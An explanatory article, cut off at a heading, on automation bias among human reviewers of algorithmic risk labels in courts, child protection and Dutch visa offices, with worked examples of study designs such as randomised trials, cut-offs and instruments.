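# Automation bias in human review of algorithmic risk labels, and how to test for it with field experiments

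## What risk labels do in human review, and what automation bias means

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong output even when other available evidence supports the right decision. Researchers first described it among cockpit crews. It now concerns public offices too, because many have an algorithm assess each case and leave the decision to an official. A judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and a child-protection supervisor sees one before deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. Benefit offices and visa offices, including the Dutch visa office, sort applications in much the same way. Officials stay in the process partly to catch the algorithm's mistakes, and legal duties of human oversight rest on the assumption that they can.

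A risk score is a number that an algorithm gives a case to express how likely some unwanted outcome is. The reviewer is the official or professional who decides the case. The risk label is what the reviewer sees, which may be the score itself, a category such as "high risk", or a recommended treatment of the case. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) points out that in some offices the output also steers cases into streams that get different amounts of human attention. A wrong label can then affect how carefully anybody reads the file, before it affects any judgement of its contents.

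### One case, from file to decision

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The point values below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a leaflet by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool.

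In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old woman for shoplifting. She has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and another charge still pending, and last year the court issued a warrant after she missed a hearing. On the failure-to-appear scale, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2, and the total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, her age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 1, and the total of 7 points converts to a score of 5. She has 2 points on the violence scale, below the 4 needed for a flag, so her report carries no flag. Software calculates the scores because Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand. It also requires the report to show all nine factor results next to the three scores, so the judge can see how each score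 was reached.

Each jurisdiction sets its own policy on what should happen to people who score 5. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the same initiative asks jurisdictions to draw up a grid that matches pairs of scores to presumptive levels of release, from no added conditions up to close monitoring. Suppose the woman's county puts every new-arrest score of 5 or 6 at the top level, so the label on her report reads "high risk, release level 3". If she had scored 4, she would not have received that label, though her risk would be nearly the same. A small difference in score that crosses a threshold makes a large difference in what the reviewer sees.

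The judge now has the label and the file, and hears both lawyers. A hospital letter in the file shows that the woman was in surgery on the day of the missed hearing. The prosecutor adds that the pending charge is about to be dropped because the police had the wrong person. Neither fact is among the nine factors. Without the missed hearing and the pending charge, her scores would be 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 5. The judge is free to act on this, since the grid gives only a presumed level of release, and under the guide judges should also weigh the charge, the lawyers' information and the person's circumstances.

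Other offices word their labels more strongly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect use a screening tool that estimates how likely a child is to come to harm within two years, according to the county's current page. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the tool's first version, used from 2016 to 2018, which showed the call screener and the supervisor one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. Above a threshold, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that an investigation should follow. Supervisors could override the flag, but the county documented and reviewed each override, so they had more to explain when they disagreed with a flag than with a score alone.

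### Two ways to go wrong

Suppose the judge orders close monitoring for the woman because the label reads "high". This is automation bias whether the judge never opened the hospital letter or read it and let the label outweigh it. In both cases, the label was wrong and the file contained the evidence to show this, but the judge followed the label anyway.

The idea developed in aviation and process control, where engineers had automated flight systems and plant monitoring to reduce human error. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Kazim and Tomlinson). In other words, people rely on the automated cue instead of carefully seeking and weighing information themselves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her later experiments, Skitka distinguishes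 two errors that can result. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it.

One of Skitka's experiments shows how narrow the definition is. Students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map, and some also had a monitoring aid that announced events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive on six more. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when the two disagreed. Reviewers of case files seldom have an always-accurate source to check a risk label against.

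The woman's case is a commission error because the judge acts on a wrong alarm. In an omission error, the judge misses a problem that the tool did not flag. This could happen with a 40-year-old man who has no record and faces a first-degree violent charge. He has no points on the first two scales and 2 on the third, which gives him the lowest possible scores and no violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research acknowledges this pattern in the guide to the matrix, and notes that many jurisdictions tell judges to consider a higher release level for such charges whatever the scores. The judge would make an omission error by releasing the man without conditions because nothing on the report stood out, when the victim's statement records his threat to come back.

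The distinction between commission and omission errors is clearer for cockpit alarms than for risk labels. A silent alarm gives no signal, but "low risk" is an output, so a judge who releases a dangerous man after a wrong "low" has arguably followed wrong advice as well as overlooked a danger. It is simplest to classify errors with risk labels by direction. A commission error is unwarranted action under a wrong "high", and an omission error is a failure to act under a wrong "low". Authors also define automation bias differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, ties it to incorrect advice and puts missing advice under complacency, meaning reduced attention. Mosier and Skitka define it more broadly to include both errors, which suits risk labels better.

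An accurate label can also mislead a reviewer. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an official who relies on one accurate piece of information and overlooks the rest, and another who uses an output for a decision it wasn't designed to inform. For example, when a defendant is charged with domestic violence, the Public Safety Assessment predicts new offences or violent offences in general, so a low score is weak evidence on whether to forbid contact with the partner.

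### When moving towards a label is right

A reviewer should still give weight to an informative label, and how much depends on how often the label is wrong. The table shows a hypothetical county where 1,000 defendants are released before trial and 200 of them are rearrested.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "high" | 140 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 300 |
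| Label "low" | 60 (false negatives) | 640 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a "high" label on a defendant the police do not arrest again, and a false negative is a "low" label on a defendant they do arrest again. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the label was right, here (140 + 640) / 1,000, or 78 percent. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because labeling every defendant "low" would be right 80 percent of the time but would not help the judge tell defendants apart. Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, even though false positives harm defendants who undergo needless monitoring or detention, and false negatives harm victims of new crimes.

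A judge who knows only that 20 percent of defendants in this county are arrested again would start with odds of 1 to 4 that a given defendant will be. The "high" label appears for 70 percent of the defendants who are arrested again (140 of 200) and 20 percent of the others (160 of 800), so it is 3.5 times as common in the first group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio. The odds become 3.5 to 4, a probability of 47 percent, which matches the table, where 140 of the 300 people labeled "high" are arrested again. After a "low" label, the probability falls to about 9 percent. A judge who made the same estimate after either label would be ignoring useful information.

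But more than half of the "high" labels are false positives. If the judge follows one of them, and nothing in the file set that defendant apart from others labeled "high", the result is an error but not automation bias, because no one could have done better with the evidence. Only cases in which the evidence in the file pointed the other way count against the judge's use of the label.

How much weight a label deserves also depends on what the reviewer has already taken into account. Four of the seven points behind the woman's new-arrest score come from her conviction and pending charge. A judge who has read about both, and is already more worried because of them, should not count them again when she sees the score. The hospital letter also removes part of the basis for the score. So the jump from 20 to 47 percent, which is right for a judge who knows nothing else, would be too large for one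 who has read this file.

### Anchoring, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Three other responses to labels are easy to confuse with automation bias. The first is anchoring, in which the first number or category a person sees influences a later judgment, whether or not it is informative. The number doesn't have to come from a machine. If a colleague had pencilled "5 out of 6" on the woman's folder, the judge might also have been more severe. Anchoring may well be one of the mechanisms behind automation bias, but an experiment that only shows or hides the algorithm's label cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of seeing any number in that place. To separate them, some reviewers would have to get the same number from a human source.

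Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion as under-compliance and automation bias as over-compliance, both of which make decisions worse. A reviewer can override a label without aversion, or follow one without automation bias. The judge who reads the hospital letter and sets the "high" label aside has used the label properly. A judge who has no other evidence and treats all 300 "high" cases in the table exactly like the 700 "low" ones has given the labels too little weight.

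Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the public sector, calls the broader habit of accepting an output that confirms one's suspicions the "just like I thought" phenomenon. A reviewer who adheres selectively might accept "high" labels for defendants from one ethnic group and look for reasons to override them for everyone else. Averaged over all cases, this reviewer's reliance on the algorithm could look moderate, even appropriate. The bias can be detected only by comparing how the reviewer treats the same label in different groups.

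### Why assign cases at random

Nobody can tell from the woman's case alone whether the label caused the decision. The judge might have ordered monitoring anyway, out of general strictness or because of something the defendant said. The label's effect is the difference between the decision the judge made after seeing it and the decision the same judge would have made on the same file without it, which nobody can observe.

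Comparing people with "high" labels to people with "low" ones does not isolate the label's effect, because their files differ too. Comparing decisions before and after an office introduces a tool is also unsafe. The evaluators in Allegheny County compared about 31,000 children from the 18 months before the launch with about 34,000 from a later 18 months, adjusting statistically for changes in the caseload. But the county had also narrowed its rule on compulsory visits from referred families with a child under seven to those with a child under four, so for children aged four to six the effect of the tool is hard to separate from that of the new rule. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes such methods as less robust than a randomised trial, which it had decided against mainly for practical reasons.

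In a randomised trial, a method like a coin toss determines whether the reviewer sees the label for each new case. The algorithm scores every case, but in the unlabelled group the result stays in the database as a hidden label. Because the assignment does not depend on the charge, the record or the strictness of the judge, the labelled and unlabelled groups are alike on average in these respects and in those nobody measured. Any new rule or scandal in the news reaches both groups at the same time. One group can still get more of the hard cases by chance, but large imbalances become less likely as the number of cases grows, and statistical tests allow for those that remain. Let D(1) be the decision on a case when the reviewer sees the label, and D(0) the decision when the reviewer does not. No one can observe D(1) − D(0) for a single case, but the difference between the two groups' average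 decisions estimates the average of D(1) − D(0) over all cases.

Suppose 600 defendants have a "high" label, which is shown to judges for half of them and hidden for the rest. The judges order monitoring for 70 percent of the first half and 55 percent of the second. Apart from chance, the label accounts for the gap of 15 percentage points. That gap is an average, so it may conceal differences between judges who followed the label closely and judges who became more lenient because of it. It also measures only how much the label changed decisions, not whether it improved them. The extra monitoring was right if it fell on people who would otherwise have been arrested again, and wrong if it fell on people like the woman with the hospital letter. To find out which, someone has to establish the right decision in each case without relying on the label.

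## Why past decisions cannot show whether labels sway reviewers

An office's past decisions can show little about whether risk labels sway its staff, even when it has thousands on file. For example, two outside teams each analysed more than two million Dutch short-stay visa applications, and neither could establish whether officers refuse people because of the label.

### Three tracks, two explanations

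The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the system in a factsheet from April 2023. The ministry builds profiles from the past five years of visa applications and their outcomes. Each profile covers at least 200 applications that share characteristics such as nationality, gender, age group, purpose of travel and place of application. An algorithm compares every new application with these profiles and with records from the border police, the immigration service and other agencies. The officer then sees one of three labels (fast, regular or intensive), which the ministry calls tracks. The track is advice on how much work to put into the file. Officers may refuse a visa only on the grounds listed in European law, which do not include the track.

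Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation with the newspaper NRC based on leaked documents, gives the example of a risk profile covering Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who apply in Paramaribo. It reports that, as of March 2023, officers refused 33 percent of applications on the intensive track and 3.5 percent on what the journalists call the normal, "low risk" track.

Two explanations fit this gap. The algorithm may have picked out applications that officers would have refused anyway, because the applicants had weaker papers or had overstayed before. Or officers may have become more suspicious when they saw the label "intensive" and more relaxed when they saw "fast". In the table, the first column of numbers applies the reported rates to 1,000 applications on each track, and the numbers in the other two columns are invented.

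| Track | Refused with the label shown | Refused without it, if labels only pick out riskier cases | Refused without it, if labels also change decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 330 | 330 | 200 |
| Low risk | 35 | 35 | 60 |

If the last column were true, the label would account for 130 refusals in every 1,000 intensive applications and 25 approvals in every 1,000 on the other track. The ministry's records contain only the first column of numbers, which is the same in both scenarios. The intensive track also gives officers a reason to spend longer on a file, and some of the extra refusals could come from real problems they found in that time. An experiment has to separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the label itself.

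Individual applicants face the same uncertainty. In August 2026, a Dutch court faulted the ministry for not explaining what role an algorithm had played in a refusal, according to the news aggregator Drimble's summary of a report by the broadcaster NOS (*Rechters tikken overheid op de vingers over migratie-algoritmes*, 2026).

### Comparing decisions with the advice

The ministry believes its records can rule out blind reliance on the algorithm. According to the government's Algorithm Register entry, *Information Supported Decision*, the ministry compares final decisions with the algorithm's advice to see whether officers automatically base approvals or refusals on it. In answer to a member of parliament, the foreign minister says that decisions do not always match the advice, and argues that this shows officers do not follow it blindly (Dekker-Abdulaziz and Bruins Slot, 2024, *Vragen van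 het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*).

This does rule out the most extreme case, in which officers treat the label as an order to refuse, since they approve two thirds of intensive applications. But a label can change some decisions without determining all of them. In the last column of the table, officers go against the "intensive" label 670 times in 1,000, and the label still causes 130 refusals. Comparing decisions with labels gives the agreement rate, which depends on how good the labels are as well as on how much officers rely on them.

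The ministry also checks the quality of a sample of finished applications each week and discusses departures from its benchmark with the officers. This may catch careless work, but if the checkers also see the track, the label could bias them in the same direction.

The ministry also rejected an earlier analysis it had commissioned from the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government IT team, partly because the team had read "fast" as a sign of an honest application and "intensive" as a sign of a dishonest one. The ministry said the track predicts only how much work a file will take. Yet its own dashboards compare approvals and refusals across tracks to check whether the label influences decisions, which it says would be undesirable. Any such influence depends more on how officers interpret the label than on what the ministry means by it, and the dashboards don't measure officers' interpretations.

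### What statistical adjustment can and cannot do

After rejecting the first analysis, the ministry hired a Canadian company, SigmaRed Technologies. Its *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), dated 7 February, mainly tests whether the algorithm treats groups of applicants unequally, but also tests whether the labels affect decisions. The data covered 2,470,413 applications from January 2019 to January 2024. The company kept only adults' applications that had a decision and either an "opportunity" or a "risk" profile. This removed almost the whole regular track, because about 99.5 percent of its applications match no profile. The company therefore compared a favourable label with an unfavourable one and had no neutral group.

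The company used inverse probability weighting, which tries to make two unlike groups comparable. Suppose that among 100 married women applying as tourists from one city, 80 have an opportunity profile and 20 a risk profile. The probability of an opportunity profile here is 0.8, so each of the 80 gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. Each profile now counts as 100 people. After the analyst does this for every type of applicant, the two weighted groups have the same mix of nationalities, ages and so on, so any remaining difference in approvals can't come from those characteristics.

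SigmaRed Technologies found that an opportunity profile was associated with a rise of about 87 percentage points in the probability of approval, even after adjusting for nationality, gender, age range, marital status, occupation, purpose of the trip and place of application.

That figure is hard to believe. The journalists reported a raw gap of just under 30 points between the tracks, and adjusting for risk should shrink it if riskier applicants get the worse label. An effect of 87 points would also mean that at most 13 percent of the applicants in the data would get a visa if they all had a risk profile, yet about 67 percent of applications on the intensive track succeed. Profiles and tracks do not correspond exactly, because matches in other agencies' records also count towards the track, but this is unlikely to explain so large a discrepancy.

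The trouble probably arises because the algorithm assigns profiles using nearly the same characteristics that the company adjusted for. If every Surinamese man of a certain age who applies in Paramaribo matches a risk profile, there are no such men with an opportunity profile for comparison. If 99 out of 100 match a risk profile, the one exception gets a weight of 100, and his case can greatly affect the result. Near-perfect prediction of who gets which profile is therefore a warning sign for weighting, because it means that few comparable people exist. The company reported that its model scored 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, and took this as a sign that its probabilities were accurate.

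Even a well-behaved estimate would have left out much of what officers see. The company mentions that applicants may lack funds, evidence for the purpose of their visit, or ties to their home country. None of these factors was in its data, and each could lead to both a worse track and a refusal. The company therefore concluded that labels and decisions correlate, but declined to say that one causes the other. Yet elsewhere in the same document, it states that the algorithm "doesn't play a causal role" in decisions, and on that basis treats the over-representation of Yemeni applicants in risk profiles as only a matter of longer processing. Its analysis does not support the claim that the algorithm has no causal role.

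### How a label can confirm itself

SigmaRed Technologies had a particular reason to want to know whether labels sway reviewers. The system runs on fixed rules rather than learning as a neural network does, but those rules use past refusal rates. One rule applies to groups in which 1 to 5 percent of applications produce a match in the migration agencies' records. Such a group becomes a risk group if officers have refused more than 16 percent of its applications. If the label itself leads officers to refuse more applications, those extra refusals raise the rate used to justify keeping the label.

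In a hypothetical group with a match rate of 2 percent, officers normally refuse 15 percent of applications. A wave of forged bank statements raises the refusal rate over the past five years to 17 percent, and the group gets a risk profile. The forgeries then stop. Without the label, refusals would return to 15 percent and the group would eventually lose its profile. But if the label adds 3 points, officers refuse 18 percent, and the group stays above the threshold for as long as the rule lasts. Its high refusal rate then appears to justify the profile.

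According to Dekker-Abdulaziz and Bruins Slot, the minister answered this worry by saying that the refusal rate on the intensive track fell from almost 56 percent in 2017 to about 33 percent. That is fair evidence against a spiral of ever-rising refusals, but much weaker evidence against a loop like the one in the example, where the rate settles at 18 percent and stays there. The track's refusal rate also depends on who is in it. If the algorithm began to send more applicants with sound papers to the intensive track, the rate would fall even if the label's influence on each decision stayed the same.

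The loop would also distort the company's fairness test. To compare two groups, the company divided the ratio of their shares in risk profiles by the ratio of their refusal rates, and accepted results between 0.8 and 1.2. A nationality with three times the usual share of risk profiles passes if its refusal rate is also three times as high. If the label caused some of those refusals, they would make the nationality's higher share of risk profiles look justified.

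### The experiment the ministry ran

SigmaRed Technologies recommended an experiment in which a design team would deliberately place applications that would normally be approved in a high-risk profile, then see whether officers refused them more often. The company did not specify a statistical test or sample size. The experiment would directly test whether officers follow wrong labels, but it would harm real applicants. In the company's data, intensive applications took a median of 13 days, compared with 6 on the fast track, and some people with good applications might be refused visas. Randomly hiding labels, both correct and incorrect, avoids giving officers deliberately false advice.

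In April 2024 the minister told parliament that such an experiment had already taken place. The ministry's write-up, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024), is dated 15 January, about three weeks before the company's recommendation. The experiment repeated a 2019 study and used fictitious applications modelled on real ones. Forty-two officers each judged six applications on paper, two with each label, and different groups of officers saw different labels on the same application. The analysts dropped one application because all 42 officers approved it. In the 206 decisions analysed, officers approved 60 percent of applications marked "fast", 68 percent of those marked "regular" and 61 percent of those marked "intensive". If labels had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.57). The ministry concluded that labels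 do not influence decisions.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than any analysis of the visa records, and the result does not suggest that "intensive" leads to refusals. But the experiment was too small to support the ministry's conclusion. Treating each decision as independent, as the ministry did, gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 percentage points fewer approvals under "intensive" than under "fast" to about 17 more. That range includes an effect as large as the one in the invented table, where 130 extra refusals per 1,000 equal 13 percentage points. The ministry had calculated that 42 officers would be enough to detect what it called an average effect, but in its formula that effect corresponds to a gap of 50 to 60 percentage points in approvals between labels, far larger than anyone had reason to expect.

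The setting also differed from ordinary work. Each application was about a dozen lines long, and officers read on the form that they could go with their first instinct and need not take long. Nobody's visa depended on the answer. The experiment had no unlabelled group, so it could compare one label with another but couldn't show what officers do without any.

### Accidents, cut-offs and timetables

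An office that can't randomise may still find something in its history that changed the label for reasons unrelated to the case. Statisticians call this an instrument. It must affect whether the reviewer sees a label, or which one, and it must affect the decision only through the label. SigmaRed Technologies considered two-stage least squares, which first predicts the label from the instrument and then relates decisions to the predicted label. It didn't run the analysis because it had no suitable instrument.

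After Allegheny County introduced its child-protection screening tool, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs and show staff the wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores staff saw with the ones the tool should have produced. A call with a correct score of 8 out of 20 might, for example, have appeared on the screen as 15. If staff investigate such calls more often than calls correctly shown as 8, the wrong score has influenced them. If they investigate such calls less often than calls correctly shown as 15, they must be drawing on something other than the score, such as what the caller told them.

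The study found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers simply obey, but scores could still sway them considerably, since people can reject many wrong scores and still follow too many of the rest. The finding also depends on the fault being unrelated to other differences between families with the same correct score. If the fault mostly affected families with long histories in the county's databases, staff might have treated those families differently whatever the screen showed, and the analyst would mistake that for a response to the error. Researchers have since run randomised trials in child protection, which do not need this assumption.

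Cut-offs offer another opportunity, because a small difference in score can change the label, as in the shoplifting case. Suppose a tool scores defendants from 0 to 100 and prints "high risk" from 60 upwards. Judges detain 36 percent of defendants who score 57, 38 percent at 58 and 40 percent at 59. If the trend continued, they would detain 42 percent at 60. They actually detain 52 percent, and the jump of 10 points is the estimated effect of the words "high risk" on defendants near the line. (These numbers are invented.)

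Albright used cut-offs of this kind to study bail decisions in Kentucky, and Stevenson and Doleac used them to study sentencing in Virginia. Both studies found that judges moved towards the tool's recommendation. Such findings depend on two conditions. First, nobody can move cases across the cut-off on purpose, which staff could do if they enter the answers themselves and know where it is. Second, only the label can change at the cut-off. This condition would fail if every "high risk" case needed a second signature or got extra review time. The estimate also provides little evidence about cases far from the cut-off, since a judge may well defer to the label for a borderline defendant but ignore it for someone who scores 95.

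The Dutch system has cut-offs too. A group with a match rate of 2 percent gets a risk profile when its refusal rate passes 16 percent, so an analyst could compare groups just below and just above that figure. But past labels may have affected the refusal rate, and therefore which groups pass 16 percent. The minimum of 200 applications is a cleaner cut-off, because a group with 195 applications should differ little from one with 205. However, the intensive track brings closer scrutiny as well as the label, so the comparison would measure their combined effect.

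A timetable can also serve as an instrument. Suppose a court has staff to run its tool only in the morning, so judges see labels in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Comparing mornings with afternoons gives only weak evidence of the tool's effect, because clerks may schedule long or serious cases for one part of the day, and judges may decide differently when they are tired. Records from before the court adopted the tool help account for these differences. Say judges used to detain 40 percent of defendants in the morning and 44 percent in the afternoon, and now detain 46 and 45 percent. Detention rose by 6 percentage points in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, which suggests that the tool added 5 points to the morning rate.

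This calculation assumes that, without the tool, both sessions would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if clerks start moving certain cases to the morning because of the tool. It also fails if judges apply what they learned from the morning's labels in the afternoon. The tool would then affect both sessions, and the estimate would usually be too small. The court could deal with the first problem by drawing lots each day, after the clerks have fixed the schedule, to decide which session gets the tool. The second problem would remain because the same judges would still sit in both sessions.

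## What simulated cases show about reviewers who receive wrong labels

Researchers who write the cases know the right answer to each one and can attach a wrong label on purpose. No real defendant or visa applicant suffers if a participant follows the label. Researchers can also give hundreds of people the same file and change one thing in it, such as the label or the person's name. The Dutch visa experiment also used fictitious applications, but the ministry compared how often officers approved them, not how often their decisions were correct.

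In some experiments with wrong or contradicted advice, about nine out of ten participants reject the advice, while in others most of the professionals follow it. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers compared the wrong advice with.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Suppose four groups of reviewers judge the same file, and the right answer is "low risk". The groups differ only in the advice they see. (The figures are invented.)

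| Advice the group sees | Share who decide correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| "High risk", from an algorithm | 60% |
| "High risk", from a colleague | 60% |
| "Low risk", from an algorithm | 90% |

Reviewers do 15 percentage points worse with a wrong label from the algorithm than with no advice, and 30 points worse than with a correct label from the same algorithm. They do equally well with a wrong label from the algorithm and a wrong label from a colleague. An office deciding whether to show labels at all needs the comparison with no advice. The 30-point difference also includes the help that a correct label gives, and the comparison with a colleague shows only that people treat an algorithm's mistakes like a person's.

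Some researchers have each participant decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance in these studies as changing a correct first decision after wrong advice. If 100 reviewers judge the file above, 75 are right at first, and 15 of those switch to "high risk", the over-reliance rate is 15 out of 75, or 20 percent. The other 25 were already wrong and the label agreed with them, so we can't tell from their answers whether they relied on it. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review that researchers count such switches, because the count leaves out mistakes people would have made anyway. However, officials usually see the label before deciding, and people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

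### When the same advice comes from a person

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) compares algorithmic with human advice in three Dutch experiments. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

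The first experiment, in February 2020, had 605 participants from the general public. When the score came from an algorithm, 11.5 percent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9 percent when it came from consultants. In a second experiment with 904 people, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 percent. With both samples pooled, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from people following the algorithm about 2 percentage points less often than the consultants to about 4 points more often. This fairly precise null result makes it unlikely that people defer much more to algorithms than to consultants, at least in this task.

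This study is weaker evidence about wrong labels. No group decided without a score, so nobody knows how many participants would have dismissed the same teacher anyway. The researchers also told everyone that the score was 95 percent accurate, which gave anyone who believed it good reason to trust the score over a personnel officer's impression. The low rate at which participants followed the score might therefore mean that they gave it too little weight, whoever had produced it.

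The second experiment also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. The odds ratio was 1.50 (confidence interval 0.95 to 2.40), where 1 would mean no difference. The result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Most of the difference came from participants who saw the consultants' score, among whom the share dismissing her rose from 6.2 to 12.9 percent. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, it rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 percent. The gap between these increases could be due to chance, but the experiment offers little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms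 in particular.

The third experiment reversed both patterns. In February 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the task to 1,345 Dutch civil servants. This time, 4.8 percent followed the algorithm's score and 8.6 percent followed the consultants'. Participants were also less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name than the one with the Dutch name (5.0 against 8.3 percent). A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Those who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms followed both sources about equally.

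Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials warier, which is plausible. But the civil servants belonged to a panel run by a government-owned organisation, and may have avoided answers that looked discriminatory. Either way, a survey taken a month after a scandal doesn't reliably show how the same officials treat labels when there hasn't been a recent scandal.

A newer experiment with the same comparison did find extra deference to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right. In the harsh version four were right, so the work deserved an 8, and in the lenient version one was right, so it deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI system had.

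A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would miss the fair grade by 3 points. On average, teachers missed it by about 1.4 points when the mark came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from AI, a raw difference of 14 percent. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' characteristics, the difference grew to 0.30 points, or 22 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. They found no clear difference for the lenient mark, but the confidence interval for that result also includes an effect of 0.30. However, in a model that combined both versions, the AI label had a larger effect for harsh marks.

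Teachers also made large errors when the wrong mark came from a colleague. The average teacher moved only about halfway from 5 to the correct grade of 8, even though the checklist let them find it by counting. This looks like anchoring on any number, with a smaller additional effect when the number comes from AI, but some teachers may have had their own views about what the work deserved, and no group graded it without a prior mark. The design also helps explain why the Dutch experiments found so little effect. A grade can move partway towards bad advice, whereas a board member either dismisses a teacher or doesn't, so a weak influence may not change the decision.

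Goulas and colleagues attribute the result partly to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. Their evidence for this is weak because they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions.

### Wrong advice compared with correct advice

In medicine, researchers usually compare wrong advice with correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms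 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. It is less clear how much of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions was caused by the wrong ones, because the readers never rated the images unaided. If they would have got 60 percent right on their own, the correct suggestions account for about 20 points of the gap.

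*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used something closer to a risk label. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk as a percentage. A language model drafted the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

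Residents early in their training chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's estimate was accurate and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. For residents who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, accuracy hardly changed, going from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. Their odds of adopting the AI's wrong answer were about a tenth of the early-stage group's (confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.3). Each group had only ten people from the same training system, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight. Early-stage residents' accuracy fell most in malignant cases. They chose correctly in 92 percent of these cases when the estimate was accurate, but 48 percent when a wrong estimate made the case look safer.

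Doctors can also follow bad advice that they asked for themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with doctors who had taken a course on AI. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult or ignore advice from a language model, which the trial's registry entry, *Trust or Verify?*, names as ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the advice had no errors. For the other, the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. The newsletter gives the reduction as 14 points, but the averages differ by 11.6, so the larger figure may be statistically adjusted.

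The 11.6 points are an average over all six cases, three of which had no errors. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 23 points. AI-Rx attributes the gap to AI exposure, but both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the second group did worse than it would have without that advice.

### Wrong advice compared with none

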